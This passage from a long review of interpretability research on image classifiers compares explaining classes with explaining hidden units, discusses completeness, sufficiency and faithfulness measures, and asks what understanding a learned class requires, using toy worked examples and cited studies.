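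Neuhaus and colleagues remove the contribution of a known spurious direction without retraining the network, by subtracting α_l(x) from the logit whenever α_l(x) is positive. Suppose a photograph of bees on a feeder gives "hummingbird" a logit of 9 and "bee" a logit of 7, and the feeder contributes 4 of the 9. The corrected logit for "hummingbird" is 5, so the network's prediction becomes "bee". For the ResNet-50 used in the search, this correction raised the score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy on ordinary test photographs by 0.6 percentage points. Part of that loss came from photographs in which the object was often out of view, so the network could only have been right by relying on the spurious feature. For other networks, the researchers looked for the direction that best matched each spurious one. The score improved less for these networks, from 0.919 to 0.925 for EVA-G, with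 no measurable loss of accuracy.

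## Why work on image classification mostly explains classes

Surveys of image classification list more methods for explaining classes than for explaining hidden units. The size of the gap depends on what a survey includes, and some reasons for it are better than others.

### Counting the methods

Poeta and colleagues list 16 methods for explaining an already trained network in terms of describing concepts. Twelve relate the concepts to classes and four relate them to units, including one method that does both. One method does neither. Thirteen of the 16 handle still images, and they divide as follows:

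| Where the method gets its concepts | Explains classes | Explains units | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that people have labelled | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Patterns in the network's activations | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Researchers who started from labelled concepts studied units almost as often as classes. Classes are studied more often overall mostly because of methods that find concepts automatically, such as ACE and CRAFT.

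The sample is small, covering papers from 2017 to July 2023, mainly from leading conferences and journals. The search used terms such as "concept-based" and "prototype", so it could easily have missed papers that describe neurons without those words. MILAN (2022) and CLIP-Dissect (2023) both describe single units and are not on the list. Adding them would change the count for images from 9 class methods and 3 unit methods to 9 and 5, although the search may have missed class methods too. But one of the three unit methods, Net2Vec, finds weighted combinations of channels, so only two of the 13 methods explain channels one at a time.

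A later survey by Wan and colleagues also finds more work on classes. They tag research on visual recognition by what it explains, with 22 works tagged "category" and two tagged "neuron", and call explaining a category the most common scenario. The tags are rough, since two studies of individual units, one of them network dissection, have the category tag but not the neuron tag. Moving both would still leave 20 works on categories and four on neurons.

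The balance is different in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations. In their 2026 study of this work in vision, Zhou and colleagues describe most of its methods as interpreting internal units. So although classes dominate research on explaining classifiers in human terms, they do not dominate all research on vision networks.

### Why classes are convenient

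*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* noted in 2018 that much of the research dealt with the input and output layers, arguably because their meaning is clear, unlike that of a hidden unit. According to Wan and colleagues, even research on hidden layers tends to stay near the output because the top layers are more likely to contain something recognisable.

If this explanation is right, the preference for classes should weaken when hidden units have names too. Poeta and colleagues also list 26 models with concepts built in, and the preference disappears among these, since 22 tie concepts to hidden units and 20 relate them to classes. One example is the concept bottleneck model, which is trained on photographs of birds labeled with both their species and attributes such as a hooked beak. A separate hidden unit learns to predict each attribute.

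The comparison is somewhat circular, since most of these models were designed to have named units. But ordinary networks seem to contain much of the same information, and mainly lack labels showing where it is. On one collection of bird photographs, linear probes on an ordinary network recognised the birds' attributes with 91 per cent accuracy, against 97 per cent for a network trained to predict them.

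A unit's name doesn't fully describe what the network has learned, though. Networks learned to treat fingers as evidence for "tench" even though the output unit had the right name. Named hidden units have a similar problem. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, note that the concept units of a bottleneck model may also learn to carry other information that raises accuracy, a problem called leakage. A label gives researchers a definite question to start from, which they can answer only by experiment.

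Classes are also easier to get data for, because ImageNet's training photographs are already sorted by class, while nobody has a ready-made collection for channel 150. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) describe a method that takes advantage of this, called ICE, in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. The user picks a class, supplies photographs of it and chooses how many parts to look for. ICE then factorizes the activations that the photographs produce. It calculates how much a part contributes to the class's logit by multiplying the part's average strength in a photograph by the output unit's weight for that part.

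Studying each class separately makes it harder to see what classes have in common. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains why a network scores one class above another by breaking down the difference between their logits. It uses a separate set of concepts for each class, and acknowledges that this provides no shared set for comparing all classes. If one study finds a snow concept for "ski resort" and another finds one for "igloo", someone still has to check whether the network uses the same feature for both.

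A class score also gives researchers something to check an explanation against. Kůr and colleagues set out the mathematics for methods that find their own concepts. Such a method turns a layer's activations h(x) into a list of concept strengths, then turns the list back into approximate activations ĥ(x). If g is the rest of the network, which computes the class score, there are two errors to measure:

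reconstruction error = typical size of h(x) − ĥ(x)

fidelity error = typical size of g(h(x)) − g(ĥ(x))

"Typical size" here means the root mean square over many images. If g never magnifies a difference by more than a factor of L, then

fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

In the toy scene classifier, the ski resort logit has weights of 3, 1 and 1 on the hidden units, so L is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. A reconstruction error of 0.1 therefore changes the logit by at most about 0.33.

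An explanation can be incomplete even when the error is low, because the concepts' contributions explain the reconstructed score, which may differ from the original. Suppose a network gives "living room" a logit of 10 and the reconstruction gives it 8, with 5 from walls and 3 from a sofa. The contributions leave a fifth of the original score unexplained. A low error also doesn't show that people understand the concepts. *FACE* (2025) presents a method that keeps the reconstructed predictions close to the network's own, but acknowledges that it did not test how this affects people's ability to interpret the results.

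Hidden features are harder to evaluate because they have no labels to check an explanation against. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapted a test from language models to the features of sparse autoencoders in vision. A program divides photographs into patches and captions each one. A language model receives the captions and activations from five photographs that strongly activate a feature, and proposes what the feature responds to. A language model then uses this proposal to predict the feature's activation on patches from ten other photographs, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

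Chiaburu and colleagues checked the test against human judgements, then compared it with established measures, such as how sparse the features are and how well they reconstruct the original activations. The established measures did not correlate with the new test or with one another. A researcher could therefore make a set of features look more or less interpretable by choosing a different measure.

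This is an advantage for classes, but researchers can also use a network's output to test descriptions of units. For example, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's activations with predicted ones and measured the effect on the network's loss.

Another common argument against studying neurons is that there are too many of them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that tens of thousands of neurons are too much information and that even hundreds of channels may be overwhelming. It proposes grouping channels and positions that are active together. But each set of groups fits only one photograph, so every new photograph needs its own.

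The numerical case for explaining classes is weaker if one counts channels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues spent about 45 seconds on each class when they searched those classes for spurious features. At that speed, one person could inspect the 512 channels in about 6.4 hours and all 4,224 channels in the network's convolutional layers in about 53 hours.

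Programs can also describe vision neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reviews several, including network dissection, CLIP-Dissect and MAIA. The greater difficulty is the quality of the descriptions, since even the best kind that Oikarinen and Weng compared predicted activations poorly.

### Better reasons for studying classes

Researchers study classes partly because it is convenient, but that doesn't show that they should. A stronger justification would have to be based on what people need to know about a classifier.

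*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the earlier explanation methods as answering the practical question of which parts of the input or of the network's representation influenced the output. People who use a classifier see only its output, so they ask about that, but usually for one image at a time. Wan and colleagues give the example of clinicians, who typically need an explanation of an individual diagnosis. Poeta and colleagues note that most explanation methods address single predictions. User demand alone would therefore favour heatmaps over descriptions of classes.

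People need a class description to judge how a classifier will treat new images. For example, a hospital considering buying a tumour classifier needs to know whether the classifier relies on the tumour or on marks left by one scanner. Comparing the class concept with the ordinary meaning of the class name can also expose a mistake, such as treating a bird feeder as a hummingbird. This is probably the best reason to study classes, because it would still hold if every hidden unit were easy to describe.

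Classes also let researchers compare networks. Every network trained on ImageNet's standard list has a "hummingbird" class, so Neuhaus and colleagues could test several networks on the same photographs of feeders. But channel 150 of one network has no particular connection to channel 150 of another, and even sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses how to transfer the removal of a feature between autoencoders that started from different random numbers.

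Two networks that share a class name may still have different concepts of that class. Researchers can also match hidden units across networks by behaviour instead of by index, as Dravid and colleagues did to find Rosetta neurons, but this works only for units with a close counterpart in the other network.

### The case for starting with units

Someone who studies a class finds only what matters to that class. In the VGG-16 scene classifier, someone studying "hangar" might have found that the network responds to airplanes, but would have seen them only as part of a hangar, and someone studying "runway" would have had to discover the response to airplanes again. Network dissection found the airplane unit without starting from either class, even though the training labels didn't include airplanes.

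Looking at only one class can also give a misleading impression of a feature. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes LENS, an online demonstration that shows the ten most important concepts for a class the user selects, such as "espresso". In CLIP, a concept that seems to represent a dog's head also responds to human heads. Someone who saw this concept only in photographs of dogs would name it too narrowly.

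Describing the units first can also save work, because many classes share units. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, names the features, and uses the same features to build classifiers for several tasks, including Places365. The features are named before the classes are chosen, so they don't depend on any one list of classes. The method does not remove spurious associations that CLIP has learned. For example, its "plane" feature also responds to airport terminals.

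Units can also help explain errors. Bau and colleagues turned a photograph of a ski resort into an adversarial example that the VGG-16 classifier labelled "bedroom". Among the four most important units for each class, those for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed no such things. A description of either class would not have shown how the alteration worked. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the new one.

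It is hard to decide which units to start with. Lee and colleagues report that weighted combinations of neurons have become the standard choice, but researchers still need a way to tell which combinations matter. In the ski resort experiment, researchers could identify the 20 important units only because they measured how removing each unit affected a class.

### Networks without a list of classes

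An image generator produces pictures instead of sorting them, so it doesn't need an output unit for "ski resort" or any other class. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) notes that most research on circuits has used networks that distinguish between categories. Generative models are harder to study this way because they output a whole reconstruction rather than one discrete prediction.

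Studying units is a natural alternative to explaining classes. Bau and colleagues examined a generator trained on unlabelled photographs to make pictures of churches. They found the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees and set them to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half the tree pixels also remained, so other units also produced trees.

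The researchers also forced 20 door units to be active at chosen positions. This often added a door whose size and style suited the building, but almost never put one in a tree or the sky. A description of the class "church" would have been little use here, because every picture was supposed to show a church. Controlling the units let the researchers build a painting program in which a user can add or remove doors, trees and domes.

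Named outputs alone do not lead researchers to concentrate on outputs. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list, so its output units are labelled as definitely as an image classifier's. Yet research on circuits in language models usually starts from a behaviour, such as working out which person in a sentence receives something, and looks for the components that produce it. This is probably because a token is only a small step towards the answer a user wants, whereas an image classifier's class is the answer.

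Some vision research now resembles this work on language models. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes mechanistic research on vision transformers as still emerging, with sparse autoencoders and circuits among its main tools. Networks trained without labels, such as DINOv3, have no learned output classes to explain. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows, with an aircraft classifier, that the same tools also work on networks that do have classes.

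Adding a class or phrase to a study of hidden features can change what the study explains. Zhou and colleagues generated images that strongly activated one sparse autoencoder feature and also matched a text phrase, as measured by CLIP. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score for the phrase rose from 4.2 to 40.8. The content of the images changed markedly, so someone interpreting the feature from the last image would mostly have seen the effect of the phrase.

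A class can still be a useful starting point for studying a network's internal parts. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search a vision transformer for the connections it uses to recognise one class. For "zebra", they run the network on photographs of zebras and on copies in which a program has replaced the animal with plausible background. They then test each connection by replacing its signal from the original photograph with its signal from the copy. If this barely changes the logit for "zebra" relative to the other classes, they leave the connection out.

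Żukowska and colleagues call the remaining connections a class circuit. To check it, they measure how accurately the network recognises zebras when only those connections carry signals from the original photographs. Their circuits needed as little as a tenth of the connections that earlier methods did. Although the explanation consists of internal connections, the researchers needed the class to decide what to remove from the photographs and to judge whether a connection mattered.

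## What would count as understanding a learned class

Researchers describe classes with pictures, lists of attributes, groups of image fragments and circuits. Whether someone who has such a description understands the class depends on what understanding requires. Seven conditions are plausible: recognition, prediction, sufficiency and necessity, completeness, faithfulness, mechanism, and comparison with the human class. They run only roughly from weak to strong, because a person can meet a later condition and fail an earlier one. For instance, someone could know every step of a network's arithmetic and be unable to guess its answer. For each condition, we can also imagine a person who meets it without understanding the class.

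### Recognition

The weakest condition is knowing what a typical member of the class looks like, as the network has learned it. Current methods meet this condition fairly well. Herdt and Otero Baguer stitched together fragments chosen to typify each class, and the network classified the result correctly for 911 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Someone might study the hundred photographs with the highest "ski resort" logit in a collection that contains no beaches, and find that they all show snowy villages. This person could then recognize a typical ski resort, but would have no reason to suspect that the network also puts beach hotels in the class because white sand activates its snow unit.

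A better collection would reveal the beach hotels, but some ambiguities remain however many photographs one collects. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that examples do not determine what a concept means. Where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and a photograph that shows one usually shows the other. Freiesleben gives a similar example in which basketballs are the only orange things in the example images, so a probe for "basketball" may have found a direction for "orange". Choosing the best match from a fixed list of concepts doesn't avoid the problem, since the right concept may not be on the list.

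Räz suggests checking one method against another. TCAV relies on example images and activation maximization relies on a search, so if both point to stripes, they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But a person has to interpret both results, and someone who never thinks of shiny tubes will miss them with either method. Räz also suggests using synthetic images in which researchers control the attributes. Grey basketballs and orange cubes would separate the two meanings of the "basketball" direction, but researchers would have to think of orange as a possible meaning before they could design this test.

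### Prediction

A person who understands a class should be able to predict how the network will classify new images, including the ones it gets wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first saw images with the network's answers, and most groups also saw a heatmap for each image. They then had to predict the network's answers on new images without heatmaps, since a heatmap can give away the answer.

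The experiment had three tasks, each with two classes:

- Huskies and wolves, where the network relied on the background instead of the animal.
- Two kinds of leaf that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- A set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

Each task had eight groups of 30 people. One group saw no explanations, and another saw maps that carried no information about the network, to check whether any map at all would help. The table gives the share of correct predictions for five of the groups, averaged over three sessions. Guessing would score 50 per cent:

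| What participants saw in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency heatmap | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Heatmaps helped most with the huskies and wolves, where participants only had to notice that the network relied on the background. On ImageNet, none of the six kinds of heatmap tested made participants noticeably more accurate than the group without explanations. ImageNet was the hardest test of whether people could foresee errors, since always giving the true class would have matched the network's answer on only half of the photographs.

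Colin and colleagues found that standard measures of how faithful a heatmap is to the network did not predict whether the heatmap would help people. A better predictor was how hard it was to tell which feature the heatmap indicated. A heatmap marks a place in the image, and that place may contain a shape, a colour and a texture.

Descriptions of classes in terms of concepts should do better, since they name the feature, but the little evidence so far is discouraging. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment with synthetic images, in which the researchers knew exactly which attributes biased the classifier. Neither concept-based explanations nor counterfactual ones, which show how an image would have to change to get a different answer, helped people identify those attributes. In another experiment they describe, participants saw four predictions with explanations and chose the one they thought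 was correct. This is a useful skill, but someone who knows a lot about birds could do it without understanding much about the network.

A person can predict a network's answers without understanding the class it has learned. Someone with a second copy of the network could run every new photograph through it and predict the first copy's answers perfectly. Requiring people to predict unaided rules this out, but someone who has watched the network label a hundred thousand photographs could still predict its answers by intuition. That person has learned something real about the class, much as a native speaker has learned a grammar, but couldn't tell anyone else what the network relies on.

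On the view that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, the apprentice lacks a compressed account. Understanding a series of observations means having a shorter description that one could use to reproduce them or predict new ones, as the equation of a pendulum replaces a long table of its positions. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

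### Sufficiency and necessity

A short account of a class might consist of the attributes that are enough for the network to choose it and those it cannot do without. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define both in terms of erasing concepts from a network's activations:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction: as long as the network keeps these, erasing any of the others leaves the prediction unchanged.
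- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction when the network keeps all the others.

An explanation is minimal if no smaller set within it would do. The grocery store classifier has the logit u + v − 0.5, where u detects produce and v detects a storefront. If a photograph shows both in full and the only other class has a logit of 0, either feature alone is enough for the network to predict "grocery store". The abductive explanations are therefore {produce} and {storefront}, and the only contrastive explanation is {produce, storefront}, because the prediction changes only if both are removed. If the constant is −1.5 instead, the network needs both features, so {produce, storefront} is the abductive explanation, and {produce} and {storefront} are the contrastive ones. A class picture would look the same in both cases, so these explanations add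 information that pictures leave out.

With 300 concepts, there are far too many sets to check. Canizales and colleagues simplify the search by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction if the network is still making its original one. They report evidence for this in their networks, but the assumption can fail when a concept counts against a class. In the toy scene classifier, the network predicts "ski resort" over "forest" when 5s + 2b is more than 3t + 2. Suppose a photograph has s = 0.8 for snow and the maximum of 1 for both trees and buildings. The network predicts "ski resort", since 6 is more than 5. It still does so with only snow present, since 4 is more than 2, so the simplified test accepts {snow} as sufficient. But restoring the trees without the buildings changes the prediction to "forest", since 4 is less than 5. By the full definition, the sufficient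 set is {snow, buildings}.

To apply the definitions to real networks, the researchers used CLIP to turn words into directions and learned a mapping between CLIP's activations and those of the network under study. They then erased concepts from the activations and ran the rest of the network on the result. They tested CLIP itself and versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on ten classes of animals and objects and ten classes of satellite images.

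A single photograph could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few recurred across images. In each of the four image sets the researchers describe in most detail, such as correctly classified cars, at least one way of erasing concepts produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones.

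Some of the explanations help show what the networks rely on. "Harbour" was sufficient for some photographs of ships, and "forest" for some photographs of deer. Others are baffling, such as "fairy", which was sufficient for some satellite images of annual crops, and one of the most common explanations for ships in CLIP, which combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". These odd concepts may be spurious features or labelling errors. Canizales and colleagues suspect that the mapping to CLIP is partly responsible for VGG-19's poor results.

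"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. One of the erasure methods changes the activations only along the directions of the listed concepts, so anything the list doesn't cover stays in place. The finding about "harbour" therefore doesn't mean that the network would classify an empty harbour as a ship.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) uses a stricter kind of sufficiency. Its "concepts" are single units in the last hidden layer, whose activations run from 0 to 1. A set of units is sufficient if fixing their activations guarantees that the network chooses the same class, whatever values the other units take. Because the output layer is a weighted sum, this can be checked exactly. For each rival class, the test calculates the smallest gap between the chosen class's logit and the rival's that the free units could produce. If that gap is above zero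 for every rival, the set is sufficient.

For the toy classifier, the gap is 5s − 3t + 2b − 2. In the snowy village, s is 1 and t and b are both 0.5. If only snow is fixed, the worst case has full trees and no buildings, and the gap is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, a tie, so snow alone is not sufficient. Snow would be sufficient if the test only erased concepts, because erasure can remove trees but can't add more. Fixing snow and buildings leaves a worst-case gap of 1, and fixing snow and trees leaves 1.5, so each pair is sufficient. Trees count against "ski resort", but fixing them at 0.5 helps because it prevents them from rising to 1.

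Hoarau and colleagues tested a network that told cats, dogs and birds apart, and needed an average of 354 of its 512 units with their most thorough search and 434 with their crudest. A reader would learn little about "cat" from a list of 354 units. The number is high because the guarantee covers the worst case, which includes combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. Bau and colleagues' ski resort experiment measured performance on real photographs instead, and 20 of 512 units retained most of the information needed to recognise the class.

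A person could know the sufficient and necessary sets for every photograph and still misunderstand the class. Suppose a direction labelled "harbour" passes both tests on every photograph of a ship but responds to any straight edge above water. The tests remain valid because they manipulate the direction, not its label. Anyone who relies on the label will expect the network to recognise harbours and will be surprised when it classifies a bridge as a ship.

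### Completeness

Even correctly named attributes may account for only part of a class. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of completeness in 2020, which Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe. It starts from the strengths of the concepts in each image. A small trained network converts these strengths back into activations, and the rest of the classifier produces an answer from them. The score is

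completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, guessing is right 10 per cent, and predicting from the concepts alone is right 66 per cent, completeness is (66 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 0.8. Räz compares a complete set of concepts to a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the prediction.

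By a rougher standard, named attributes are far from complete, since the objects and parts on Zhou and colleagues' list accounted for about a third of a scene class's score on average.

Yeh and colleagues' measure can also give a high score to meaningless concepts. Kumar and Ahuja tried it on a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. When they used random directions as the concepts, the reconstructed activations led to the network's own top class for 97.6 per cent of images. When they used the output layer's own weights, which should be a perfect explanation, agreement was only 9.0 per cent. Random directions probably score well because many of them together preserve most of the information in a layer, and the small network, which has about a million adjustable numbers, learns to extract it.

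The failure is partly due to measurement, but completeness would be too weak a condition even with a perfect measure. The 150,528 pixel values of a photograph are a complete set, since the network's answer depends on nothing else, but someone could know that "ski resort" depends on them without knowing anything about ski resorts. Räz makes the related point that Yeh and colleagues' method gives researchers little control over whether the concepts it finds are meaningful.

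### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a fair test should use only what the reader of an explanation sees, which is usually a list of concepts and a number for the importance of each. The reader is presumably meant to multiply each concept's strength by its importance and add up the results. They therefore calculate

explained logit of class i = Σ_k (importance of concept k for class i) × (strength of concept k in the image)

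and compare the explained logits of all classes with the real ones. After converting both to probabilities, they add up the absolute differences and divide by two. If the network's probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18 and the explained ones are 0.60 and 0.40, the error is (0.22 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.22. An error of 0 means that the probabilities are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap at all.

This measure passed the test with random concepts. The error was 0 for the output layer's own weights and 0.883 for random directions with random importances. Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find their own concepts, with five concepts per class:

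| Method | Same top class as the network | Probability error | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

By this measure, the last three methods were about as unfaithful as random explanations or worse. CRAFT and ICE had scored above 0.9 when Akash and colleagues tested how quickly a network's prediction recovered as they added concepts back. That experiment used a different network, but Kumar and Ahuja object to all tests that remove or restore concepts. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may produce activations unlike any the network has encountered, making its behaviour unpredictable.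 The same objection applies to abductive and contrastive explanations, which depend on erasing concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja's measure may be somewhat unfair to methods like CRAFT. CRAFT's importance scores measure how sensitive the output is to each concept, and were not designed as weights that add up to a logit. If the scores are too small, the explained probabilities will be spread almost evenly over the classes, and the error will be large even when the top class is right. But multiplying all the scores by a constant would not change the order of the classes, and that order was almost unrelated to the network's (rank correlation 0.068). Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work poorly on other images.

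Only the two MCD methods improved steadily as the number of concepts per class grew, and they soon levelled off. These methods allow a concept to be a group of directions, so each concept can account for more of the network's behaviour.

A small error on this measure would still be evidence only about the outputs and the last layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a stronger requirement, explanatory faithfulness, which also covers the steps in every earlier layer.

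Perfect faithfulness doesn't guarantee understanding either. The full list of VGG-16's 138 million weights describes the network's computation exactly, but reading it wouldn't help a person understand what the network has learned about ski resorts. Colin and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that an explanation can be too detailed for people to follow or too simple to be true, and that the most useful ones lie in between.

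### Mechanism

To understand how a class works, a person would also need to know what the parts of the network do and how they combine. The toy classifier meets this condition because two short formulas show that snow raises the gap between the logits by 5 and trees lower it by 3.

The parts of such an account need to represent what their names suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria for this from Harding. Activations represent snow if they carry information about snow, if the network uses that information, and if they can misrepresent. The first two criteria resemble Freiesleben's coactivation and functional role. The third requires a different experiment, in which a researcher copies the activations for snow into the network while it processes a photograph without snow. In the toy classifier, changing s from 0 to 1 for a July photograph of the village raises the probability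 of "ski resort" from 8 to 92 per cent. The network classifies the summer village as if it were snowy, which is the error we would expect if s represents snow.

Knowing what each part does doesn't tell us how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement. Cells in both halves of a brain region were active during the delay. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore the other, which the activity of either half alone could not have shown. Similarly, two snow units in a classifier are substitutes if removing either one has little effect on the network's recognition of ski resorts but removing both ruins it. The network needs both units if removing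 either one ruins that recognition.

Researchers have parts of such accounts for real classes. They can name the four units that matter most for "ski resort" in one VGG-16 network and find the connections that a vision transformer needs for "zebra". But when Kim, Han and Kwak traced classes through the layers of a ResNet-50, their concepts left out much of what the layers contained, and therefore much of the mechanism.

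Suppose an engineer who has never heard of skiing works out the whole mechanism of the toy classifier. The engineer knows that sand activates the snow unit and correctly predicts that the classifier will label a street of beach hotels a "ski resort", but doesn't know that this label is wrong.

### Comparison with the human class

The engineer needs to know where the network's class differs from what people mean by the class name. Researchers have made progress on this without understanding whole mechanisms. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues found hundreds of spurious features, such as bird feeders for "hummingbird".

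A list of features is not enough for the comparison, because two concepts can involve the same features but with different weights. Freiesleben makes this point about the panda that a network labelled "gibbon". Even if some texture on the panda is typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it. A person and a network might therefore both use texture and shape but disagree about the panda because they rank the two differently.

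What a class covers may also depend on the network's other classes. Räz draws an analogy with research on colour words, which found that the way languages divide up colours is close to the best trade-off between accuracy and a small vocabulary. An extra colour word splits one category and also shifts the boundaries of the others. If networks form concepts under similar pressure, one cannot fully compare a network's "ski resort" with the human concept without considering the network's other classes. Whether "ski resort" includes bare snowfields, for example, may depend on whether the network also has a class for glaciers. Räz acknowledges that this is speculative and that there are few methods for studying a network's concepts as a set.

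Knowing every difference between a learned class and the human concept is not enough to understand the class without some account of what produces those differences. For example, someone could memorise every photograph on which a network and a careful panel of people disagree about "hummingbird", but might never notice that most of the photographs show feeders.

### Classes that rest on features people cannot see

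Ilyas and colleagues concluded that if a classifier relies on patterns too faint for people to notice, no explanation of it can be both meaningful and faithful. If they are right, nobody could fully understand the concepts that most ordinary classifiers learn.

People seem able to understand a learned class even when they cannot perceive the pattern that defines it. Suppose a classifier calls an image a "gibbon" whenever every second pixel is one grey level brighter than its neighbours. No one could see this pattern, but anyone can understand the rule after reading one sentence, and could predict the classifier's answers with a program that magnifies the contrast. A class would be impossible to understand if it had no short description. For example, if "gibbon" depended on ten thousand faint patterns with nothing in common, magnifying them would not make the class understandable.

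Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish a machine's unfamiliar concepts, which people could learn with effort and good explanations, from possible "alien" concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. They call the hope that alien concepts play little part the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that people could understand everything important to the machine's behaviour, and its weak form that they could understand most of it. They offer no argument that either form is true, but note that interpretability research could hardly succeed if both were false.

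The evidence from image classifiers doesn't settle the matter. The invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues studied carried over to new photographs and new networks, so they are regularities rather than noise. A shorter description of them is therefore possible in principle, but the shortest one anyone has may still be another network. Freiesleben suspects that people leave many more useful features unused than they use. Even so, people may not have needed those features, rather than being unable to grasp them. The unnamed part of the scene classes' scores is also poor evidence of alien concepts, since it includes everything missing from Zhou and colleagues' list.

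### Understanding for a purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Making a crude change to a network requires a less precise explanation than guaranteeing its behaviour. The best explanation also depends on the concepts a person already has, so "striped like a perch" may help an angler but not someone who doesn't know the fish. On their view, it makes sense to speak of interpreting a network only relative to a chosen level of precision and a chosen way of measuring that precision.

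How well ICE explains the network depends heavily on the measure. Its explanations predicted the network's top class for 98.9 per cent of the photographs, which might be enough for someone who only wants to know which class the network chose. But they misplaced 63 per cent of the probability, so they would not show how close the network came to choosing another class.

The purpose of an explanation also determines which of the seven conditions matter most. A hospital choosing a tumour classifier needs to predict its errors and know whether it relies on marks left by a scanner, so prediction and comparison matter most. An engineer who wants to remove that reliance without retraining the network needs to know which directions or units are responsible for it. A scientist who wants to know what the network has learned about tumours also needs to know the mechanism.

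Once the hospital has decided which errors matter, whether its staff can foresee them is a question of fact, not taste. An experiment like the one by Colin and colleagues could answer it. Asking the staff whether they feel they understand the class would not be enough, because they may feel that they do and still fail to foresee those errors.

### Where single units come in

A person could meet the criteria of recognition, prediction and comparison without knowing anything about single units, by studying photographs and the network's answers to them, though looking inside the network may suggest which photographs to try. A person can also test sufficiency and necessity from outside, for example by painting the snow out of a photograph. Completeness and faithfulness, as researchers have measured them, require access to at least one hidden layer, but the concepts can be directions that involve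 many units.

An explanation depends on facts about units only if it names units, as the explanations of Hoarau and colleagues do. In the version of the toy classifier that mixes snow and trees into the units u and v, the gap between the logits becomes u + 4v + 2b − 2, where u runs from 0 to 2 and v from −1 to 1. The minimal sufficient sets for the snowy village change from {snow, trees} and {snow, buildings} to {u, v} and {v, b}. The class concept stays the same, so this change reflects only how the network stores its information.

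Understanding a classifier's mechanism requires facts about some of its internal parts. Which parts to use depends on the network, since single units suit the original toy classifier but the mixed version has to be explained using directions in activation space.
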